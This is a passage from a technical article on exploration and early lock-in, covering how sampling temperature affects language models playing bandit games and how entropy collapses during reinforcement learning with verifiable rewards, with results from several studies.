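| 4 | 0.25 | 0.311 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.193 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.144 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.117 |

For $\lambda$ between the two values, a policy stays evenly spread or collapsed, depending on how it starts. With four answers and $\lambda = 0.28$, for example, a collapsed policy keeps about 86% of its probability on one answer. The range depends on the reward. With ten answers and a reward for matching the majority of 16 samples, it is 0.363 to 0.546.

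Neither method can correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang proved that exploration never changes the order of the answers if it treats them all alike, so an answer that starts behind another stays behind it. Such exploration can still keep the correct answer among the samples.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model, on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common initial answer was wrong for half. They gave a bonus for answers that were rare within each group of eight samples, instead of an entropy bonus. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model had collapsed on 66% to 79% of the problems counted in the measure, across runs. With a bonus slightly above the predicted threshold, it had collapsed on at most 2%.

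The researchers had added this bonus before a standard step that divides rewards by their spread within the group. Near collapse, that spread is small, so the division magnifies the reward for agreeing. A bonus added after the division is not magnified, and at the same strength the model still collapsed on 62% to 77% of the problems. The later bonus had to be two to four times as strong to prevent collapse.

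With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct for 71% of problems, compared with 56% without it. But a single sample was correct 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. When a separate scoring model picked the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus, 52.6% without it and 60.3% before training.

### Exploring early or for ever

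Arthur also describes a case in which all adopters are alike and the technology that starts out slightly worse improves faster. Suppose A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each adopter, while B's starts at 9 and rises by 0.3. Everyone adopts A, although B would be better after a few adoptions. At the start, four trials of B in a row would lift its payoff above 10, and those four adopters would together give up about 2 in payoff compared with choosing A. After 100 people have adopted A, its payoff is 20, so B would need 37 trials in a row to catch up, and the total payoff given up would be about 207.

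A permanent floor on exploration may not help here. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, B gets one adopter in twenty, so its payoff grows by 0.015 per round while A's grows by 0.095. B's payoff would grow faster than A's only if random choices sent more than a quarter of adopters to B. A short run of trials at the start prevents lock-in to A, which a small floor could not do however long it lasted.

In the other models, preventing lock-in likewise takes a stronger intervention as one option's lead grows. In Hwang and Hwang's model with ten answers, the weight $c$ needed to prevent collapse is 0.1 when the answers are equally likely, 0.18 when the leading answer has 20% of the probability and 0.28 when it has 50%. In the first example from Arthur's model, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 is enough for a type-R adopter to choose A when B leads by 7, but it must exceed 13 when B leads by 50.

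Arthur therefore recommends acting at the start, for instance by having a central authority fund trials of promising but less popular technologies. Someone still has to guess which ones are promising, and trying many is expensive. In *Tortoises and Hares*, Cowan (1991) found that central control of such choices can raise the expected value of the outcome, but that one technology still wins, and it may not be the best.

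A permanent floor on exploration is enough when neglecting an option doesn't change it. Crime rates in the patrol model don't depend on where the officer goes, so occasional random visits eventually give accurate estimates if the software uses average incidents per visit instead of totals. The estimated rates for the two busiest Oakland areas were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. If the software chose between them by coin toss on one day in ten and otherwise sent the officer to the first, it would take roughly 300 days to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

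## Does a higher sampling temperature make language models explore in bandit tasks?

A language model can play a bandit game without special training. In each round, the experimenter sends it a description of the task and the past choices and rewards, and the model answers with the next arm. Language models often lock in to early choices when they play this way. Raising the sampling temperature stopped this in one small model but had no effect in another. In larger models, it either changed little or made the choices erratic.

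### A temperature on words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each position it computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and it draws the next token with probability proportional to $e^{\text{logit}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. This is the softmax formula, but a logit reflects how likely the token is to come next, given the text so far and the model's training, rather than an arm's estimated reward.

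Suppose arm A has started badly and the model is about to name an arm. The token "B" has the highest logit, the logit of "A" is 5 lower, and 100,000 tokens that name neither arm each have a logit 20 lower than that of "B".

| Temperature | Chance of "A" | Chance of an answer that names no arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 14% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 81% |

A higher temperature makes A more likely up to a point, beyond which the many meaningless answers take probability from both arms. A *top-p* filter limits the problem by keeping only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. But a strict filter removes A as well. With $p = 0.5$ and a temperature of 1, only B would be left.

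If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the temperature also applies to every word of the reasoning. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *DORA Explorer* that differently worded text can still lead to the same action, so more varied wording does not guarantee more varied choices.

Logits also depend on information that a bandit algorithm ignores, such as the names of the arms. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a three-armed problem and varied these names. When the names were random strings, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had about the same regret as UCB. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B had 79% of the largest possible regret, compared with 27% for Gemini and 15% for UCB. The rewards had no noise, so trying each arm once would have been enough to identify the best one.

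The models also explored much more when the average rewards were −25, −50 and −75 than when they were 75, 50 and 25. Softmax over empirical means would behave the same in both cases, because the rewards differ only by a constant.

The earlier proof that a fixed temperature rules out permanent lock-in therefore does not apply to language models. It requires that the learner keeps returning to A and that the rule favours A once its estimate is accurate. A positive temperature may ensure that a language model keeps returning to A if the logits stay within bounds, but nothing guarantees that the model will favour A even with an accurate estimate. The experiments below last at most 500 rounds, too few to tell permanent lock-in from prolonged lock-in.

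### The 2024 experiments

Several later studies copy the design of Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a problem with five buttons, one of which paid with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. Five two-way choices gave 32 versions of the prompt:

- The model pressed buttons or recommended advertisements.
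- The prompt either hinted at the need to explore or stayed neutral.
- The history was a raw list, or a summary with each arm's number of pulls and average reward.
- The model named one arm or gave a probability for each.
- It answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

A run counted as a suffix failure if the model never chose the best arm in the second half. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 failed in five of ten runs at temperature 0 and four of ten at temperature 1. With the hint, the summary and step-by-step reasoning, it failed in three of ten runs at temperature 0 and two of ten at temperature 1. Differences of one run in ten are too small to distinguish from chance. The greedy rule failed in 48% of 1,000 runs, and Thompson sampling in 1%.

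With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 failed about as often as the greedy rule, but it chose the arm with the best average in only 52% of rounds, and in 46% at temperature 1. A learner that applied softmax to the averages at a low temperature would have chosen that arm far more often, so something other than a low softmax temperature was making GPT-4 get stuck on arms.

Some prompts asked the model for a probability for each arm, and a program then drew the arm from those probabilities. This made the choice of arm random, as it would be in a bandit algorithm. The researchers tried two of these prompts with GPT-4 in the main test. Neither led to suffix failures, but the model kept spreading its choices almost evenly over all five arms and never settled on the good one.

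The only combination that avoided both problems was GPT-4 at temperature 0 with the hint, the summary and an extra reminder to reason step by step. In a longer test of 40 runs and 200 rounds, it had a suffix failure rate of 3%, compared with 12% when a raw list replaced the summary. Its exploration came from the model's reasoning about the record, not from random sampling.

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration with Foundation Models* that models explored better when a short prompt told them to find out which arm was best than when it told them to pull the best arm. With the better wording, GPT-4 kept up with Thompson sampling and UCB on two-armed problems when the arms' mean rewards differed by at least 0.4, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2.

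### Temperatures above 1

Gurjar and colleagues ran the most direct test of temperature, using Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, on the same five-button problem. They tried four fixed temperatures and one that fell from 2 to 0 during each run. The table gives results from 20 runs of each language-model method and 1,000 runs of the greedy rule and Thompson sampling.

| Method | Suffix failures, 200 rounds | Regret, 200 rounds | Suffix failures, 500 rounds | Regret, 500 rounds |
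|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 90% | 36 | 90% | 90 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 90% | 36 | 90% | 90 |
| Temperature 1 | 95% | 38 | 85% | 87 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 25% | 28 | 0% | 35 |
| Falling from 2 to 0 | 10% | 22 | 0% | 37 |
| DORA | 0% | 15 | 0% | 29 |
| Greedy rule | 47% | 20 | 47% | 49 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.2% | 18 | 0% | 26 |

Pressing buttons at random would give a regret of 32 after 200 rounds and 80 after 500, so the model did worse than chance at temperatures up to 1. Its regret of 90 matches what it would get by pressing a single button throughout each run and happening to choose the best one in two of twenty runs.

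At a temperature of 1.5, all 20 runs of 500 rounds still chose the best button at some point in the second half, and regret fell by more than half. But the model pressed other buttons, or gave no valid answer, in about a third of rounds. Gurjar and colleagues conclude that temperatures above 1 prevent consistent exploitation and produce more invalid answers. They also say that the falling temperature led to lower regret than the fixed ones. That is true at 200 rounds, but at 500 rounds the fixed temperature of 1.5 had slightly lower regret.

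The falling temperature did not help a second small model, Qwen-2.5 7B. Over 200 rounds it had a suffix failure rate of 90% and a regret of 36, the same as at temperature 0. Even the high temperature at the start apparently failed to make the model switch from its first button, probably because that button's logit was so far above the others. While a softmax learner needs a temperature that suits the scale of the rewards, a language model needs one that suits the scale of its logits, which differs between models and can change with the prompt.

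The paper proposes DORA, a method that applies softmax to whole answers. The model lists possible actions, and a program scores each one by the probability the model assigns to its wording, scaled to between 0 and 1. The program then draws an action by softmax, with an inverse temperature $\beta$ that rises from 0 to 40 over the run. A quarter of the way through, $\beta$ is only 0.7, so the early choices are almost random among the listed actions. Halfway through it is about 3, and most of the cooling comes near the end. On a harder problem with nine arms and 500 rounds, DORA had a suffix failure rate of 5%, compared with 95% for the same model at temperature 0. DORA's regret was 46, about the same as the greedy rule's 47.

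The temperature that helped Llama in the button task badly hurt its performance when an action took several words. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games that Gurjar and colleagues also used, the model's score fell from 39 at temperature 0 to 14 at temperature 1 and 0 at temperature 1.5. At higher temperatures, the model produced more commands that were incoherent or that the game could not accept.

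### Larger models on two arms

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 with 200 runs of 100 rounds in each condition. The models had to answer with a single token, X or Y. In one condition, both arms gave a reward with probability 0.25. At temperature 0, the models chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, which tossing a coin would almost never produce. They switched arms after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded choices. At temperature 2, DeepSeek still stayed with the same arm after about 85% of unrewarded choices.

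Staying with one arm doesn't lower the expected reward when the arms are equal. In the other condition, X gave a reward with probability 0.75 and Y with probability 0.25, but the models nearly always tried X first out of habit, so they started with the better arm. The experiment therefore shows that the models rarely reconsider, but not how often they would get stuck on a worse arm.

When the temperature rose from 0 to 2, Gemini-2.5 went from choosing the better arm 98% of the time to 65%, and its rewards fell from 74 to 50 per 100 rounds, which is what choosing arms at random would earn. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in rewards to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid, which could explain a loss of one or two rewards per 100 rounds. Most of the loss came from choosing the worse arm more often.

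The researchers also fitted the choices with a simple learner that applies softmax to running estimates of the two arms' rewards. The fitted inverse temperature was close to 5, the highest value the fit allowed, in almost every condition, whether the sampling temperature was 0 or 2. Only Gemini-2.5 at temperature 2, with unequal arms, had a much lower value, 0.93. With an estimate of 0.25 for the current arm and 0 for the other, an inverse temperature of 5 would make the learner switch 22% of the time, far more often than the models did at temperature 0, so the true values were probably higher. Because of the limit, the fit could not have detected a fall from, say, 20 to 10.

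In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same success rates as the running example. A model had to pass each simple arithmetic question to one of two simulated peers, A and B, which answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The prompt listed each peer's record and included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Each of the 30 runs lasted 50 rounds.

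Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to ask peer A either almost all of their questions or almost none, though GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others in some versions of the task. Fifty rounds are too few to rank these peers reliably, so a sensible learner would still be dividing its questions between them. Qwen ran at a temperature of 1.2, so a setting above 1 did not prevent early commitment in this test. GPT-4 and GPT-5 ran at their default settings.

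### Training a model or giving it an algorithm

If sampling noise doesn't reliably produce exploration, one alternative is to train the model on bandit problems. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on problems with five arms and normally distributed rewards. They trained the models on runs of up to 50 rounds, then tested them on 64 new problems for 300 rounds each. The table shows the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

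| Learner | Share of rounds on the best arm | Best arm never chosen after round 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 63% | 0% |
| Rewarded with the payouts | 80% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded according to the arms' true means | 81% | 6.2% |
| Shown worked UCB calculations | 81% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for agreeing with UCB | 86% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 81% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 72% | 25% |

All four kinds of training lowered regret, and all four introduced suffix failures that the untrained model did not have. The numbers are small (9.4% is six runs out of 64), but the model's written reasoning points to a cause. The model that earned rewards for agreeing with UCB ended up using a formula of its own in 98% of its explanations. It valued each arm at

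$$\hat\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}},$$

where $n_a$ is that arm's number of pulls. Unlike the bonus in real UCB, this one does not grow while the arm waits, so the model can lock in permanently, like the agents with fixed-width confidence bands described earlier.

Chen and colleagues suggest that training had this result because UCB mostly chooses the arm with the highest average late in a run, so the model could earn most of its reward for agreeing with UCB by simply choosing that arm.

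Another option is to leave the exploration to an algorithm. In a further test by Choi and colleagues, the peers succeeded with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and a run counted as locked in if Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. With the ordinary prompt, 50% of runs locked in, the rate expected if the model had picked a peer by coin toss and stuck with it. The rate was 23% when the prompt contained the UCB formula, and 0% when a program calculated the UCB scores and the model only had to read them. The researchers ran this test at several temperatures but report only one figure per method, so we can't tell from it whether temperature had an effect.

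In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) had GPT-4o carry out the steps of Thompson sampling itself. One call keeps a written record of beliefs about each arm. A second call draws a plausible success rate for every arm from that record, and a third picks the arm with the highest rate. They used Krishnamurthy and colleagues' five-armed problem, with 20 runs of 100 rounds.

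When the temperature of the second call was 1 or lower, the drawn rates in many runs favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and the model behaved greedily. At 1.2, its regret was lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling. A higher temperature helps here because it varies the numbers the model writes down as guesses about the arms, which makes its choices more varied. But 1.2 was one of four settings tried on a single problem. Arumugam and Griffiths warn against broad claims from 20 runs, and they expect the runs at lower temperatures to have linear regret over a longer horizon.

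### Models that nobody has tested

The models in these temperature comparisons are old or small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are among the newest models tested on bandit tasks, but neither of the studies that tested them compared temperatures. Nobody appears to have published a bandit test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 at any temperature. The high failure rates of Llama-3.1 8B are therefore poor evidence about these newer models.

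The closest recent test is *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026). Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, searched for the best of 160,000 simulated proteins using 60 noisy measurements. For each measurement, a model could choose a new candidate or repeat an earlier one. Only the quality of the final pick counted, so this is not a standard bandit problem. Karim and Keon also did not vary the temperature.

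Some models repeated measurements too often and others too rarely. On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted rules spent 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. Opus 4.7 spent 75%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14% and often relied on a single lucky measurement. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to the rules, at 44%. All five models ended with a worse candidate than the rules did. On one of two sets of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol's average pick was better than that of every scripted rule, though its lead over the best rule is uncertain.

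Opus 4.7 and two older models repeated candidates so often largely because they ran out of new ones worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, while a running summary of the results changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. More random sampling might not have helped, since most random candidates in this task do not work.

Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). Anyone who wants the model to explore more has to change the prompt or let a separate program choose the arm.

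## Does temperature stop a language model's outputs from narrowing too early in reinforcement learning?

When a finished model plays a bandit game, the temperature only affects its choices, but in reinforcement learning it can also change what the model learns, because the sampled answers are the training data. Training often makes a model's answers much less varied within the first few hundred steps. A higher fixed temperature is a poor remedy, because over a long answer it adds more nonsense than useful variety. Starting each answer at a high temperature and lowering it along the way works better in small models. Narrowing is not always harmful, though, since some models whose outputs narrow sharply still do well.

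### Answers as arms

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running a piece of code. The model samples several answers to a problem, often eight, and each earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then gives answer $i$ the score

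$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

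Each problem is thus a bandit in which every possible answer is an arm and every sample is a pull. The learner is a gradient bandit with the group's average reward as its baseline. Unlike the earlier gradient bandits, it has far more arms than it could ever try, and it uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem changes its answers to others.

Researchers usually measure variety by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions in its answers. In *entropy collapse*, this average falls to nearly zero early in training, and accuracy usually levels off at about the same time. The answers can still vary after a collapse, because the entropies of successive tokens add up. An average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens gives as much variety as an even choice among about 22,000 answers.

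Narrowing can reinforce itself. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its samples and by a diagram in 2%, and fails in many different ways in the rest. Both methods are always right, but a gradient bandit's average update to an answer is proportional to that answer's own probability, so the preference for algebra rises 15 times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the diagram's probability falls. The diagram appears in 15% of groups of eight samples when its probability is 2%, but in under 2% of groups when its probability is 0.2%. Once algebra reaches nearly 100%, all eight answers are right, so every score relative to the group's average is zero and no update brings the diagram back. This does no harm on this problem, but a harder one may require a diagram.

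### How closely accuracy follows entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. As long as nothing in the training propped entropy up, accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ closely followed

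$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depended on the model and the training data. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Two other training algorithms gave the same curve as GRPO. According to the formula, accuracy cannot rise above $b - a$, its value at zero entropy, and Cui and colleagues conclude that the model trades entropy for reward until none is left.

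However, a good fit does not show that low entropy causes the plateau. Learning which answers are right both raises accuracy and lowers entropy, and both level off when there is little left to learn. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since studies with other models or training data found different patterns.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, improved a model's accuracy without a lasting loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that applied only when entropy fell below its starting level. The bonus's weight grew for as long as entropy stayed below that level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then hovered around its starting level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, kept rising and ended above that of ordinary training.

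### Why entropy falls

If an update changes the preference for answer $a$ by $\delta_a$, the entropy changes by approximately

$$-\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\ln p_a,\; \delta_a\bigr),$$

where the covariance is taken over the model's own choices. Entropy falls when the update favours answers that are already likely. If training moves an answer from 90% to 95% in a two-way choice, entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.20. If it instead rewards the unlikely answer and lifts that from 10% to 15%, entropy rises to 0.42. A pretrained model's likelier answers tend to be the better ones, so the first case is more common. Cui and colleagues tracked this covariance in Qwen2.5-7B and found that it stayed positive throughout training and was larger for easy problems than for hard ones.

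A few tokens account for much of the effect. In the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues penalised large updates on 0.02% to 0.2% of tokens. Entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in ordinary training. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion.

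Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, estimated for each token whether its update raised or lowered entropy. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average entropy started at about 0.25 and dropped sharply within 50 steps, because the updates that lowered it outweighed those that raised it. This is partly a restatement, since the total change is the sum of these contributions, but it leads to a remedy. If the two kinds of update would lower entropy by $D$ and raise it by $I$, the training method multiplies the raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and the lowering ones by $1-\lambda$, with

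$$\lambda = \frac{D-I}{D+I}.$$

With $D = 3$ and $I = 1$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both sides come to 1.5, so entropy stays level.

The table shows their results. Accuracy is an average over six mathematics tests, and the last column gives the share of AIME 2024 problems that the 7B model solved at least once in 32 tries.

| Training method | Entropy of the 7B model | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Solved in 32 tries |
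|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch of answers | Collapsed | 45.5% | 44.8% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Collapsed | 50.1% | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 | Ran away after about 400 steps | 47.8% | 48.0% | 50.1% |
| Balanced updates | Steady | 52.4% | 51.9% | 62.4% |

Making one update per batch instead of eight added about five percentage points, although entropy still collapsed. Balancing the updates added only about two more. It is hard to see how balancing achieved even that, because $\lambda$ averaged just 0.001 during training, which changes the updates by a tenth of a percent. For each method, Xu and colleagues reported the saved version of the model that did best on these same tests, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

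### A higher fixed temperature

Developers usually sample training answers at a temperature of about 1, and entropy collapses at that setting. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, also tried fixed temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 with small Qwen and Llama models, and entropy fell from the start of training.

Raising the temperature makes a model try unlikely approaches more often, but it also adds senseless tokens to long answers. Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer in which one early token determines whether it uses algebra or a diagram. At a temperature of 1, the diagram has a probability of 1%, which rises to 2.1% at 1.2. Suppose also that every position has 10,000 senseless tokens, each with a probability of one in ten million at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, 61% of answers contain none of them, but at 1.2 only about one answer in 1,500 does. Not every senseless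 token ruins an answer, but many will.

A fixed temperature does not stop the loop either. If the training method computes the update at the same higher temperature used for sampling, raising the temperature acts like lowering the learning rate. As with any gradient bandit, this delays commitment but does not prevent it.

### Cooling within each answer

Yang and colleagues therefore lower the temperature in the course of each answer, a method they call *Exploratory Annealed Decoding*. Early tokens settle the approach, and later ones mostly fill in details. The temperature for token $t$ is

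$$\tau_t = \max\bigl\{1 + \tau_{\max} - e^{t/d},\; \tau_{\min}\bigr\},$$

with $\tau_{\max} = 1.2$. For the smaller models, $\tau_{\min}$ is 0.1. The number $d$ starts at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step, because answers get longer during training. At the start of training, the formula drops below 1 at the fifth token and reaches 0.1 by the nineteenth. After 100 steps, this takes about 96 and 390 tokens. The method is therefore as much about cooling the bulk of the answer as about heating its start.

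To support the idea, the paper shows that Llama-3-8B's entropy tends to fall as the answer goes on, and that branching off from early tokens gives better results than branching off from late ones. Information theory doesn't guarantee this decline, although the paper presents it as a consequence. For example, a model that always opens with the same stock phrase and then picks a method has more entropy later on. Yang and colleagues allow for this in practice by holding the temperature at 1 during such openings.

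They tested the schedule on mathematics problems with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. With it, the models solved more problems at least once in 16 tries than with any of the three fixed temperatures, and entropy no longer fell steadily from the start. The advantage shrank when the models sampled more answers per problem during training (16), as one would expect if extra samples also help find rare answers. The 7B model gave plausible but wrong solutions when the temperature went too low, so its minimum temperature had to be 0.8.

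### Sampling at one temperature and updating at another

Cooling each answer creates a mismatch, because the training method updates the model as if it had drawn every token at a temperature of 1. The running example shows what can go wrong. Let a gradient bandit without a baseline sample A and B at temperature $\tau$ but compute its updates from the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ at temperature 1. The average update is zero when

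$$\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{1/\tau} \cdot \frac{0.6}{0.5} = \frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

At $\tau = 1.2$, the learner drifts towards $p_A = 75\%$ and, on average, stays there instead of committing to A. At $\tau = 0.6$, it drifts away from a balance point of 43%, so if $p_A$ falls below that, the average update favours B, although A is better. Sampling at a higher temperature than the update uses therefore preserves variety, but the learner never stops choosing B some of the time. Sampling at a lower temperature can reinforce an early mistake. When the two temperatures match, the average update always favours A.

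Subtracting the group's average reward removes this bias if the model makes a single choice. Some of the bias remains in a long answer, because the average for the whole group differs from the average for answers that share the same opening. When an opening leads to better results than the group's average, the update also pulls the model towards the sampler's distribution.

The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies an update by the sample's probability at temperature 1 divided by its probability at the temperature used to draw it. A token with a probability of 1% at temperature 1 and 2.1% at the sampling temperature would count a little less than half. These ratios multiply across an answer and can become very large. For example, 500 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a combined ratio of 145, and a few such answers would then dominate the update. Yang and colleagues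 cap the ratios, which keeps training stable but leaves some bias.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, both small models solved more problems at least once in 16 tries with the uncorrected schedule than with fixed temperatures. With the corrected schedule, only the Llama model clearly did. But the uncorrected schedule's gains faded as training went on, and on a stricter measure, based on the worst of 16 answers, the gains lasted only with the correction.

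### Entropy bonuses and the opposite failure

The weight of an entropy bonus is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference and that 0.01 sent entropy out of control. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods.

The number of possible answers helps to explain this. With an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$, the best policy is a softmax over the true rewards with temperature $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a right answer is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely as a wrong one. With two arms, that policy would almost always choose the right one. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ different texts of 500 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense, so the exact optimum would be close to pure noise. Training avoids this optimum only because it starts far from it and moves in small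 steps.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment with an entropy weight of 0.01, entropy and answer length rose sharply after about 400 steps. The model then solved fewer AIME problems in 32 tries than the models whose entropy had collapsed. Jin and colleagues prevented such a rise by reducing the weight whenever entropy was above its target.

Other remedies can also raise entropy too much. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained Qwen3-8B with a variant of GRPO that lets each update raise a rewarded token's probability by up to 28% instead of 20%, which favours rare tokens. Entropy jumped between steps 10 and 80, and after step 100 it stayed high and erratic while accuracy stalled.

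Wu and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to answers that score below the group's average. Making a sampled answer less likely shifts probability to all the others, including nonsense, as a high baseline does in a gradient bandit. The team therefore replaces the average with a baseline of 0 or 1. In one setting, the baseline is 0 if at most 60% of the group is right, so only the right answers affect the update. Otherwise it is 1, and only the wrong answers do. With this change, entropy stayed steady and accuracy kept improving.

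*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide based on training with one or a few graphics processors, describes both failures in a single project. The entropy of a small search agent collapsed at step 30, and later exploded in the second and third versions of the training.

### Rolling back after a collapse

Another approach is to undo a collapse after it happens. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Their system detects a collapse when, for several checks in a row, entropy has dropped sharply while rewards have stayed flat. It then restores the model from before the drop, raises the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005, and lowers the learning rate by a quarter. The rollback brings back the model's earlier preferences,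 whereas raising the collapsed model's temperature would have flattened its preferences but kept their order.

After training resumed from step 20, entropy eventually recovered, and the model did better on validation questions than it had in the original run. This was a single run, and the resumed part lasted only five steps, each of which took about 25 minutes to generate the answers. The bonus and the learning rate changed together, so it is unclear which of them helped. At step 25, the model scored 42.3% with 75 rounds of tool use but 35.7% with 50, so comparisons depend heavily on the number of rounds allowed.

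### When narrowing is ordinary learning

Tang and colleagues do not count every fall in entropy as a failure, since a model should become more certain as it learns what works. A gradient bandit that finds the best arm also ends with zero entropy. It would be a sign of harm if the model solved fewer problems even when given many tries.

Xu and colleagues' results show little of this narrowing. After training with one update per batch, and after its entropy had fully collapsed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered AIME 2024 problems correctly 32.6% of the time but solved 61.3% of them at least once in 32 tries. Its answers must still have varied a good deal, or the two figures would have been about the same. Keeping entropy steady raised the second figure to 62.4%, a gain of a third of a problem on a 30-problem test.

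Jin and colleagues found no consistent link between entropy and accuracy during training either. On five mathematics tests, the rank correlation between them ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. On a coding test it was −0.89, so accuracy rose as entropy fell, and on an instruction-following test it was 0.63. But as entropy collapsed, the model became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones, and its confidence became a less reliable sign of which answers were right.

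Much of the gain from this kind of training may come from raising the probability of good answers that the model already gives. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training on about 600 problems worked roughly as well as training on 17,000, which would be surprising if the model had to discover a new method for each type of problem. When good answers are common, losing some of them does little harm, as in the bandits with many good arms.

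Exploration matters much more when right answers are rare. If right answers make up 7% of a model's output, a group of eight samples contains at least one 44% of the time. If they make up one in 10,000, the problem has to come up about 1,250 times, with eight samples each time, before a right answer is likely to have appeared even once. A temperature of 1.2 could cut that to about 270 times if a single token accounted for the rarity. But if the model lacks the right approach, rewording the wrong one will not help. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute this limit to both temperature and entropy bonuses.
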